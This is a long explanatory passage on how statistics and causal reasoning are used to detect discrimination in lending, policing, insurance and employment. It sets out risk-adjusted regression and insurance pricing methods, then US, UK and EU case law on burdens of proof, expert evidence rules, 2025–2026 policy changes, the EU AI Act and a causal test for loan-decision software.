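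The condition held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and police searches. However, the researchers could only estimate the risks, and they knew whether people repaid loans only for those who had received one. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in decisions about whom to search.

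### Three measures of disparate impact

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, compare risk-adjusted regression with two other measures. One compares error rates, such as how often a judge jails people who would not have broken their bail conditions. The other is based on whether a different policy would work as well with a smaller disparity.

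They argue against error rates because these also suffer from inframarginality. Suppose a judge can tell exactly which defendants have a 10 percent chance of breaking their bail conditions and which have a 40 percent chance. She releases the low-risk defendants and jails the high-risk ones. Group 1 has 30 high-risk defendants out of 100, and group 2 has 40 out of 100. Among defendants who would have kept to their conditions, she releases 63 of 81 (78 percent) in group 1 but only 54 of 78 (69 percent) in group 2. She could close that gap only by jailing some low-risk defendants or releasing some high-risk ones.

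A lender that looks only at postcodes predicts the same risk for everyone in a poor neighbourhood, so an auditor who runs a risk-adjusted regression on the same data will find that the lender treats equal risks equally. But the lender refuses many people there who would have repaid, which a comparison of error rates could reveal. An auditor who prefers risk-adjusted regression therefore needs to collect information that the lender could have used but didn't.

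Grossman and colleagues tried the measures on about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. In most of the ten largest police agencies, the gaps remained among people with the same estimated chance of carrying something illegal. For most of those agencies, the researchers also found a search rule that an officer could apply by adding two small whole numbers. They expected the rule to yield at least as much contraband with no more searches and smaller racial disparities.

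A more accurate policy doesn't always reduce a disparity. In the lender example, high-income borrowers repay 91 percent of the time and low-income borrowers 90 percent. If the lender approved the same number of people as now but strictly in order of predicted repayment, it would approve everyone in the high band and a tenth of the low band. It would then approve 73 percent of men and 46 percent of women, widening the gap from 11 points to 27. Statistics can't settle whether a one-point difference in repayment justifies that gap.

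### Where causal questions return

Risk-adjusted regression requires estimating how people would have turned out if the decision had gone the other way, but lenders see repayment only for applicants they approve. Suppose loan officers ask about savings, which the auditor's data don't include, and approve only applicants who have some. Among applicants with otherwise identical files, 95 percent of those with savings would repay and 75 percent of those without. The auditor sees repayment only for those with savings, so her model predicts 95 percent for everyone with such a file.

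If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have savings, she will find a 20-point gap against women at equal predicted repayment, even though the officers applied one rule to both sexes. Savings are a hidden common cause of approval and repayment, so the gap is another case of omitted-variable bias. With equal numbers of men and women, her estimates are 20 points too high for half the applicants, or 10 points on average. Her sensitivity analysis will include the correct gap of zero if she sets $\epsilon$ at 10 points, but a smaller value might exclude it, so she has to consider what the officers knew when she chooses $\epsilon$.

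Biased outcome records, such as arrests or performance reviews, would distort the risk estimates too. Even accurate records leave the earlier problem of borrowers who default because a prejudiced employer won't hire them. These borrowers really are riskier, so risk-adjusted regression will find no unjustified gap if a lender refuses them. People who think the lender should not pass on the effects of the employer's prejudice will still want to know what caused the defaults.

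The auditor must also decide whether to use the protected attribute to predict the outcome. If she includes race and one group defaults more often than its members' loan files suggest, a lender that marks down every member of that group will appear to be responding to risk. Grossman and colleagues note that this can conceal disparate treatment. Their main analysis still included race and gender, because these might stand in for lawful factors missing from the data, and the results were similar without them.

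All of this assumes the two sides agree on what the decision is for. New York's police might argue that frisks deter crime in dangerous neighbourhoods, so officers there should also frisk lower-risk people. When Jung and colleagues controlled for location in the earlier version, the odds ratio stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians. In the latest version, they analysed three groups of precincts separately and found similar disparities. But in the precincts where nearly all the people stopped were not white, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the risk estimates could have reversed the result.

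Risk-adjusted regression requires an agreed outcome to predict, and some decisions don't have one. Grossman and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where people disagree about what makes an admission successful. The method therefore couldn't have settled the argument over Harvard's personal rating. To use it in the Oracle case, the parties would first have had to agree on how to measure what each employee's work was worth.

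### Must a variable cause the outcome, or only predict it?

Insurers have long argued about this, and their professional standards traditionally favour prediction. *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2023) quotes a 1988 Casualty Actuarial Society principle that a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of expected costs. On this view, a variable that improves the estimate is acceptable whether or not it causes accidents.

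A hypothetical car insurer shows a weakness in controlling for whatever predicts the outcome. Men cost the insurer $600 a year and women $400, whatever they drive. The law forbids it to consider sex, so it prices by car size. Men are 80 percent of the drivers of large cars and 20 percent of the drivers of small ones, so the insurer charges the expected cost of $560 for a large car and $440 for a small one. Both prices are accurate on average, but car size predicts costs only because it is correlated with the driver's sex.

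European Union law forbids insurers to price by sex either directly or indirectly, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing*. Their discrimination-free price uses the expected cost for each sex and car size, but weights the sexes by their shares of all customers instead of their shares among drivers of that car:

$$\text{price}(x)=\sum_a E[\text{cost}\mid X=x,A=a]\,P(A=a)$$

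If half the customers are men, everyone pays $0.5\times600+0.5\times400=500$ dollars. This is the earlier confounder adjustment, with sex as the common cause of car size and cost. If large cars also did more damage regardless of who drove them, their drivers would still pay more, and so would men on average. The formula therefore treats car size as an allowed variable. Anyone who objects to men paying more through car size needs a method that separates the paths from sex to cost, and some researchers have developed such methods for insurance.

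*A fair price to pay*, by Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), uses causal graphs to examine this kind of proxy discrimination, which insurers can't prevent just by deleting the forbidden variable. But an insurer that never records race can't calculate a price like this for race. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that most of these methods assume the insurer has such data.

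Credit scores are a harder case than car size. Suppose people with low scores make more insurance claims, and that this holds within every racial group. The score is then more than a stand-in for race, but it may not cause accidents. Perhaps careful people both pay their bills and drive well. A driver whose score falls because of a hospital bill will then pay more for insurance even though she drives as she did before. The correlation could also break down if a government removed medical debts from credit files, because many scores would rise without anyone driving better.

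Insurers can reply that every pricing method is wrong about some people. A driver with an accident on her record, for example, may only have been unlucky. If insurers ignore a variable that predicts claims, people who make few claims pay more to cover those who make many. In the car example, women then pay $100 more than they cost to insure.

Lenders have an even stronger objection to a causal requirement. A missed payment last year may not cause a default next year, because an unstable income may cause both, but few people would forbid lenders to consider missed payments. Proving causation can also require impractical experiments, such as giving money to randomly chosen borrowers. A strict rule could exclude most of the information lenders use, including much that is unrelated to race or sex.

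Requiring a variable to predict the outcome within each protected group is a workable minimum. It would rule out car size in the example and allow missed payments, and a firm with data on the groups could check whether a variable meets the requirement without a complete causal graph. But it would also allow a variable that predicts the outcome because of earlier discrimination, such as a job history that prejudiced employers cut short.

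Showing that a trait causes the outcome wouldn't be enough to justify using it either. In a review summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Barry and Charpentier find that people have objected to insurance classifications for three reasons: some were pure stereotypes, some relied on correlations that weren't causal, and some relied on real causes that society chose to stop insurers from using. Even if sex did affect accidents, European insurers couldn't charge men more for it.

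People can disagree about whether a variable justifies a higher price or is something customers should be protected from. *A Scalable toolbox working paper* (2025), a study of about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec, treats a low credit score as a sign of economic hardship and examines what would happen if regulators banned insurers from using it but did nothing else. Most customers might get a modest discount, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15 to 30 percent too much because other variables can stand in for the score.

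## What does the law require parties to show about causes?

Discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires parties to present statistics, an identified practice, a business reason for it and sometimes a better alternative to it. Nobody has to draw a causal graph, but each of these involves a claim about part of one, and the law determines which side has to prove that claim.

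Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employee claiming disparate impact must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes it. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would work as well with a smaller impact. To "demonstrate" a point under the Act means to persuade the court of it, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side that has to demonstrate the point loses on it.

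| What has to be shown | Who must show it in the US | Who must show it in the EU and UK | Part of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disparity | Claimant | Claimant | $A$ and $D$ are associated |
| A practice behind the disparity | Claimant | Claimant, unless the pay system is opaque | An arrow from $V$ to $D$, and a link between $A$ and $V$ |
| A justification | Employer or lender | Employer or lender | $V$ causes or predicts $Y$ |
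| A better alternative | Claimant | Employer or lender has to show that the practice is proportionate | Another rule for $D$ would serve $Y$ as well |
| Worse treatment because of the attribute | Claimant | Claimant, until the facts suggest discrimination | A direct arrow from $A$ to $D$ |

### Showing a disparity

A claimant can begin by showing an association between group and decision. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The first lender in the running example approved 52 percent of one group and 68 percent of the other, a ratio of 76 percent. The lender in the later loan table approved 54 percent of women and 65 percent of men, a ratio of 83 percent. If these were hiring rates, only the first ratio would fall below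 the threshold. The Guidelines also allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the loan table, chance could not plausibly explain the 11-point gap.

The result of even a simple comparison depends on whom the claimant includes. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other, generally better-paid workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination from that contrast and said the racial makeup of the workers in the better jobs should be compared with that of the people qualified for them. This amounts to controlling for qualifications, so it assumes that such a control is allowed and that the employer's own discrimination didn't affect those qualifications.

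In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Court accepted a much wider comparison, using national figures. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which would have excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. The state objected to this comparison, but the Court replied that women who knew they were too small might never have applied, so data on applicants could be misleading. Police records that omit people whom officers chose not to stop have the same selection problem.

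### Linking the gap to a practice

The claimant next has to show that a specific practice causes the gap. Congress overrode part of *Wards Cove* in 1991 but kept this requirement, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office gives legal advice to the executive branch, and its opinion is the fullest statement of the Trump administration's position.

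The legal question here is the attribute's effect along one path through the graph, which can differ from its total effect. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state still promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates were no defence to a claim about the test.

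In the loan table, the use of income lowers women's approval rate by 15 points, and the lender's apparent preference for women raises it by 4. Under *Teal*'s reasoning, the lender couldn't defend its use of income by raising that preference to 15 points to equalise the overall approval rates. The larger preference would also be disparate treatment of men.

#### What "robust causality" means

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas group claimed that a state agency approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it required "robust causality" between the agency's policy and the disparity. The claim should fail, for example, if federal law had largely dictated the agency's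 choices. The following year, the trial judge dismissed the claim because the group had objected to the agency's use of discretion in general and had not identified a specific practice that caused the disparity.

The Court didn't explain how much of the graph a claimant must prove, and appeals courts have disagreed. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required all adult residents to prove they were in the country legally. The claimants' figures suggested that about 36 percent of the state's Latino residents were undocumented, compared with about 4 percent of everyone else. The appeals court held that these figures were enough to link the policy to a disparity.

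Another appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019). Landlords around Dallas refused tenants who paid with government housing vouchers, and most voucher holders there were Black. The court objected that the landlords' policy had not caused most voucher holders to be Black.

In both cases, a group is associated with $V$ (immigration status or vouchers), and a landlord uses $V$ to make a decision. In *Reyes*, the claimants had to prove the association and the landlord's use of $V$. The court in *Lincoln* also wanted proof that the landlords were partly responsible for the association, which landlords and lenders seldom are.

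The Office of Legal Counsel also calls for proof that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity. A court could apply this test if the practice and the external factors each produced a separate part of the gap. But in the loan table they produce the same 15 points together, because the lender prefers high incomes and more men than women have them. The whole gap would disappear if either the preference or the income difference did, so the data give no basis for attributing, say, 5 points to the lender and 10 to the labour market. Under a strict rule against external factors, the employees in *Griggs* would also have lost, because Duke Power didn't create the schools that left fewer Black employees with diplomas.

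#### Essop v. Home Office

The UK Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Essop v. Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a general skills test to be promoted to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37 percent of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why, but the Court of Appeal had ruled that the claimants needed to explain the reason.

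The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that claimants under the Equality Act 2010 have to show that a rule puts their group at a particular disadvantage, but not why it does. Lady Hale pointed out that the rule and the reason the group finds it harder to satisfy are both "but for" causes of the disadvantage, meaning that removing either one would remove the disadvantage. The reason may lie outside the employer's control, as when women do more of the childcare.

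The claimants therefore had to show that the test affected promotions and that pass rates differed by race or age. They did not have to identify the variables between race and the test score. This makes sense because the employer was better placed to investigate its own test and could still defend it as justified.

Each claimant also had to show that the test had disadvantaged him or her personally. Failing the test was enough to show this, but the Home Office could reply that a candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not finishing. An individual's claim could therefore fail even if the test was shown to disadvantage the group.

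Since January 2024, the Equality Act has also allowed some claims by people who don't belong to the disadvantaged group but suffer substantially the same disadvantage. For example, if a lender's postcode rule disadvantages Black applicants, a white applicant refused under the same rule might be able to claim. The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted such a claim in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian power company put electricity meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read hers.

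### When only the firm knows the practice

An employee can't identify the practice that lowers her pay if her employer won't reveal how it sets pay. The 1991 Act excuses a claimant from naming a specific practice if she shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. The court can then treat the whole process as one practice. This exception might cover decisions that a manager makes by weighing everything in his head, but it might not cover a machine-learning model with 500 inputs, because anyone with access to the model can vary one input at a time.

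The EU's Court of Justice had gone further two years earlier in *Danfoss* (1989). The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. Their union used data on 157 workers to show that men in two grades earned 6.85 percent more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer has to prove that it doesn't discriminate.

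Under this rule, a claimant can rely on an association between sex and pay, without showing the whole causal graph, until the employer reveals how it sets pay. This assigns the burden of proof sensibly, because Danfoss could look up which factors affected a pay supplement and the union couldn't.

The Court then considered the possible factors one by one. If "flexibility" meant quality of work and women systematically scored lower, the Court reasoned that Danfoss must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. In graph terms, the Court ruled out any link between sex and quality of work, so a quality score that differed by sex had to be biased. The earlier promotion example makes the same assumption about skill.

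If flexibility instead meant willingness to work at different times and places, the Court accepted that women might score lower because of their duties at home. Danfoss could still use this criterion if it mattered for the specific tasks those employees performed, and the same applied to training. The Court required no special justification for rewarding length of service, but since *Cadman* (2006) employers must justify it if an employee raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in the job in question.

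#### The Pay Transparency Directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 makes much of this a routine duty. It gave member states until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Employers must base pay on objective, gender-neutral criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. Employees can ask for the average pay of women and men who do the same work or work of equal value.

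Larger employers also have to report their pay gaps, with the first reports due in June 2027 from those with at least 150 workers. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if all of the following are true:

- Average pay for women and men differs by at least 5 percent in some category of workers.
- The employer hasn't justified the difference with objective, gender-neutral criteria.
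- The employer hasn't corrected it within six months of reporting it.

Danfoss's gap was 6.4 percent of men's average pay, so it would have exceeded the 5 percent threshold. The assessment must give reasons for the differences and cover whether people returning from maternity, paternity, parental or carers' leave received the pay rises that others got while they were away. Missing a pay rise while on leave is a specific path from sex to pay that employers can examine with their own records.

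Sorting jobs into categories has the same effect as controlling for category in a regression. If an employer puts two jobs in separate categories, its report leaves out any pay gap between them, including one that exists because women are steered into the lower-paid job. The directive partly guards against this by requiring categories to reflect the value of the work and giving workers' representatives a role in defining them.

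Employers also may not ask job applicants about their previous pay. This blocks one of the paths alleged in the Oracle case, from salaries at earlier employers to salaries at Oracle. If an employer breaches its transparency duties, it generally has to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the employee hasn't produced facts that suggest it did.

### Justifying the practice

A firm that defends a practice makes a claim about $V$ and the outcome $Y$. In *Dothard*, Alabama said that its height and weight rules identified people strong enough to be guards, but it offered no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required. The Court added that the state could have tested applicants' strength directly. By that reasoning, if strength was the mediator that mattered, the state should have measured it instead of using height and weight, which excluded many strong women.

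US law has generally accepted prediction as a justification. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing a statistically significant relationship between scores and job performance, without showing that whatever the test measures causes good performance. Under the Guidelines, the employer should also consider whether its measure of performance is biased, which matters if the measure is a supervisor's rating.

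The Office of Legal Counsel considers these validation rules unlawful. It would presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would find liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. This presumption assumes the link between $V$ and $Y$ without evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate that link. It also covers the kind of requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

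The Office argues mainly that a stricter rule pushes employers to consider race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful. An employer in that position faces a dilemma. However, New Haven lacked strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related or that the city had refused a better alternative, so good validation might have helped it avoid the dilemma.

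#### Who has to find an alternative?

Under the 1991 Act, an employee can win if the employer either fails to justify the practice or refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the employee to prove such an alternative in every case. It reasons that an employer who rejects an alternative with no disadvantages probably wants the disparity.

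To prove an alternative, the employee has to make a causal claim about what would happen if the employer adopted a rule it has never used. Grossman and colleagues made such a claim when they proposed simpler rules for police searches, but they had records of about 1.5 million stops. An employee usually has only the records the employer hands over, and the employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

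In Britain and the EU, the employer has to show that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Courts can consider less harmful alternatives when they decide this, so the employer has more reason to look for them. Employers can still win, as in *Naeem v. Secretary of State for Justice*, which the UK Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*. The prison service paid chaplains partly by length of service. It had started to employ Muslim chaplains on salaries only in 2002, because there had previously been too few Muslim prisoners, so Muslim chaplains had shorter service and lower average pay. This innocent explanation didn't prevent a claim of indirect discrimination, but the prison service won because it was already moving to a shorter pay scale and the tribunal accepted the remaining differences as a justified part of the transition.

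### Who has to deal with missing variables?

Claims of disparate treatment concern the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An auditor who changes only the sex field on a loan application does the same, so the legal test, like the audit, leaves out indirect effects. Title VII also covers cases in which sex was only one of the employer's motives.

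Employees can rarely run such a test on a manager, so they use regressions. Employers reply that the regressions leave something out. *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) is still the leading case on that objection. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had separate Black and white branches until 1965 and continued to pay Black employees less after merging them. A regression that controlled for education, job title and length of service found a gap of $331 a year in 1974 and $395 in 1975. The court of appeals rejected the regression because it didn't include every measurable influence on salaries, such as differences in how much each county contributed to them.

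The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It held that missing variables normally affect how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court can consider it. Claimants need to show only that discrimination is more likely than not, and a regression that includes the major factors can help them show this. The Court criticised the extension service for saying that many factors affected salaries without trying to show that those factors explained the gap.

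That criticism agrees with the formula for omitted-variable bias. Suppose some counties paid $1,000 a year more than others. That difference would explain a gap of $331 only if white employees were 33 percentage points more likely than comparable Black employees to work in the higher-paying counties. An employer that only lists influences on pay has drawn the arrows from those variables to $D$ but hasn't shown that any of them differ between the groups.

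*Bazemore* is less helpful when the missing variable may be tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), female professors challenged their pay, and their expert left academic rank out of some regressions on the ground that the college had discriminated in awarding it. The court of appeals said the question was whether rank was tainted at that particular college, and it accepted the trial judge's finding that the women hadn't shown it was. OFCCP lacked the same kind of evidence in its case against Oracle.

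### How judges screen expert evidence

A US judge can exclude an expert's analysis before a jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) requires judges to check this themselves, for example by asking whether a method can be tested and how often it goes wrong.

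The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, by Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025), gives judges guidance but isn't binding law. The federal courts' research centre and the National Academies published it on 31 December 2025. Its authors include David Card, Harvard's expert in the admissions case.

Kaye and Stern (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, the manual's statistics chapter, that suitably designed statistical studies are generally admissible and that the argument is often about how much weight a study deserves. But a judge may exclude a study if the expert applied a good method badly, relied on unsuitable data or used a method that doesn't fit the question.

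The requirement of fit is important when the two sides assume different graphs. Suppose a woman claims that her manager paid her less because of her sex. An estimate of the total effect of sex on pay, including effects through education and earlier jobs, may be accurate but address a different question. An estimate that controls for job grade may have the same problem if she claims that the company discriminated in assigning grades.

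Judges have become less willing to leave every dispute over a missing variable to the jury. In *People Who Care v. Rockford Board of Education* (1997), an appeals court said a study that leaves out salient explanations has no value as causal evidence and is inadmissible. Rule 702, as amended in 2023, explicitly requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The committee behind the amendment said many courts had wrongly treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis as a question of weight rather than admissibility.

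*Bazemore* is still compatible with the amended rule, because the Court said only that missing variables "normally" affect a regression's weight and that some regressions would be too incomplete to admit. A court will probably admit a claimant's regression if it lacks only a minor factor. But if it omits the main determinant of pay, the court may exclude her expert's testimony entirely, unless she has evidence that this variable is tainted by discrimination.

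Kaye and Stern also address the risk that an expert tries several models and reports only the most helpful. They say lawyers can ask how the expert arrived at the analysis, which alternatives were considered and what results those gave. The parties should exchange data and methods before trial, and in some cases they might have to describe their planned analysis before collecting data. Kaye and Stern cite an earlier expert panel that objected to lawyers consulting several experts in turn without telling the last one about the others. Without such disclosure, a court might see one regression with a narrow confidence interval and not learn that five others gave the opposite result.

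The manual's separate chapter on regression, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), covers omitted variables and the sensitivity of results. Its section on causal modelling discusses before-and-after comparisons, difference in differences (comparing how two groups change over the same period) and instrumental variables. An instrumental variable shifts the suspected cause and must have no other route to the outcome. An expert who uses this method therefore assumes that certain arrows are missing from the causal graph, even if nobody draws the graph.

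### The US rules in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect on a given law depends on whether anyone besides federal agencies can enforce that law.

Employees can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII after they file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC closed all its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025 (de Kervor and Levine 2026), and the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII the following June. The opinion binds no court, though employers will probably use its arguments. Despite its title, Epstein Becker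 Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, written for employers, says the opinion does not end disparate-impact liability.

The law on credit is less certain. The CFPB's new rule removed an "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law centre that opposes the change. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received also opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell. On 12 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the CFPB that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination, because it lacks the wording about effects found in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act.

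No Supreme Court decision settles the question for credit, so borrowers have a weaker legal basis than employees. But de Kervor and Levine report that a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict under both the credit and housing statutes in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage* (2025), and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Mortgage borrowers can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and other lending unrelated to housing (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

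The federal housing department, HUD, proposed on 14 January to drop its 2013 regulations on discriminatory effects, which set out who has to prove what (HUD, 2026). A final rule would remove that framework but not the right to sue that the Supreme Court recognised in *Inclusive Communities*. HUD had already withdrawn a 2016 guide that explained how to prove such cases after that decision, according to NCLC (2026). Courts would have to work out the meaning of "robust causality" without HUD's help.

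The federal government has retreated furthest from disparate-impact liability in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in these programmes, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce its disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation later made matching changes. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Under these departments' rules, someone who can prove every arrow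 from race to a harmful decision has no federal disparate-impact remedy.

#### State rules

The federal changes don't repeal states' own discrimination laws. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations on 15 December 2025 for housing, lending, employment, public accommodations and contracting. They cover a practice that "actually or predictably results" in a disproportionately negative effect, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor. The word "predictably" suggests that a claimant need not wait for a disparity to appear. To predict one, she would need most of a causal graph, including how the practice works and how the relevant characteristics differ between groups.

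Illinois has also moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. New York reminded lenders that its own fair-lending law still applies. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen states said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation.

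Conditions on federal funding may limit what states do. In March 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD over guidance from September 2025. They allege that the guidance unlawfully ties funding for state and local housing agencies to limits on enforcing protections that go beyond federal law, according to National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026).

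A national lender can therefore face different legal requirements for the same model. If it uses income to decide on personal loans, New Jersey may require it to justify a disparate effect even if it didn't intend to discriminate, while the CFPB will object only if the lender intentionally used income as a proxy for a protected trait. For mortgages, a private claimant can also demand a justification under federal law.

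### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates bias before anyone brings a claim. It classes most AI systems for hiring people or assessing their creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems that are trained on data will have to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

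The Act doesn't specify which measure of bias a provider should use or which variables to control for. It does single out one causal problem, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, a lender that refuses most applicants from one district will have few repayment records from there, so the next version of its model may also rate applicants from that district poorly. A provider has to look for such feedback, but it can document its work with data checks and test results instead of a causal graph.

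The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Without these data, they often couldn't measure even the raw disparity. People affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could learn from the explanation that her short job tenure counted against her, but not whether discrimination by her earlier employers had shortened it.

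## What can a legal body reasonably demand of a causal graph?

Courts and regulators already decide who must prove which part of a causal argument, but they rarely require a party to write down the graph it relies on. Two proposals suggest what such a filing could contain. One covers only what a regulator can test inside a bank's software, and the other covers claims about the world outside it.

### Testing the bank's own system

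Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a bank that needs a regulator's approval for a program that decides on loans. The bank can keep the program's workings secret, but it must disclose what data it collects about applicants, where the data come from, which inputs the program uses and how the bank calculates them. It must also ask applicants for their protected attributes, though not for use in deciding their applications. Finally, it must let the regulator run the program on any application she chooses.

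The bank then asks the regulator to approve some inputs as allowed variables. Chockler and Halpern expect the bank to argue business necessity, for example that without salaries its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. They offer no formula for judging such arguments. In one of their examples, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because those analysts have done best in the past, and this preference puts Black applicants at a disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern expect people who disagree with the regulator's choices to challenge them in court.

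Let $r$ be an applicant's record, and let $r'$ be the same record with one or more protected attributes changed. $L(r)$ is the list of allowed inputs that the bank calculates from the record, and $N(r)$ is the list of all its other inputs. The system is fair if, for every possible $r$ and $r'$,

$$D\big(L(r),N(r)\big)=D\big(L(r),N(r')\big)$$

An applicant's sex may change the decision only through the allowed inputs. This must hold for each applicant, not just on average. The start-up described earlier would therefore fail this condition, because it favoured men among younger applicants and women among older ones.

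A system judged fair can be judged unfair once the regulator allows an extra variable. Suppose a program approves every small loan, and approves a large one if the applicant has a high salary or a low impulsivity score. In the bank's inputs, every woman has a low salary and a low impulsivity score, and every man has a high salary and a high impulsivity score, so the program approves everyone. If the regulator allows salary, she must keep a woman's salary low when she changes the woman's sex to test the program. The impulsivity score still rises, so the program refuses the large loan. The system now counts as unfair because the higher salary no longer offsets the effect of sex through impulsivity.

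The condition has a gap, because changing one field leaves the rest of the record alone. If a bank works out from social media which religious holidays people celebrate, changing an applicant's stated religion won't change her old posts. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a test for proxies. Among applicants with the same allowed inputs, the other inputs should reveal almost nothing more about the protected attribute:

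$$\frac{\big|P(A=a\mid L=l)-P(A=a\mid L=l,\,N=n)\big|}{\text{sd}(A)}<\varepsilon$$

Here $\text{sd}(A)$ is the standard deviation of the attribute, and the regulator chooses the threshold $\varepsilon$. She checks every combination of inputs that enough applicants share, because inputs that are harmless separately can reveal the attribute together. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but be correlated with high salaries only among men.

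In the earlier loan table, women make up half the applicants but 67 percent of the low income band. The test divides this difference by the standard deviation of sex, which is 0.5, and gives $0.167/0.5=0.33$. With a threshold of 0.1, income fails unless the regulator has allowed it. The result is the same whether sex affects income or income affects the recorded sex, so the procedure avoids the dispute over that arrow. However, it leaves the hardest question, which variables to allow, to the regulator.

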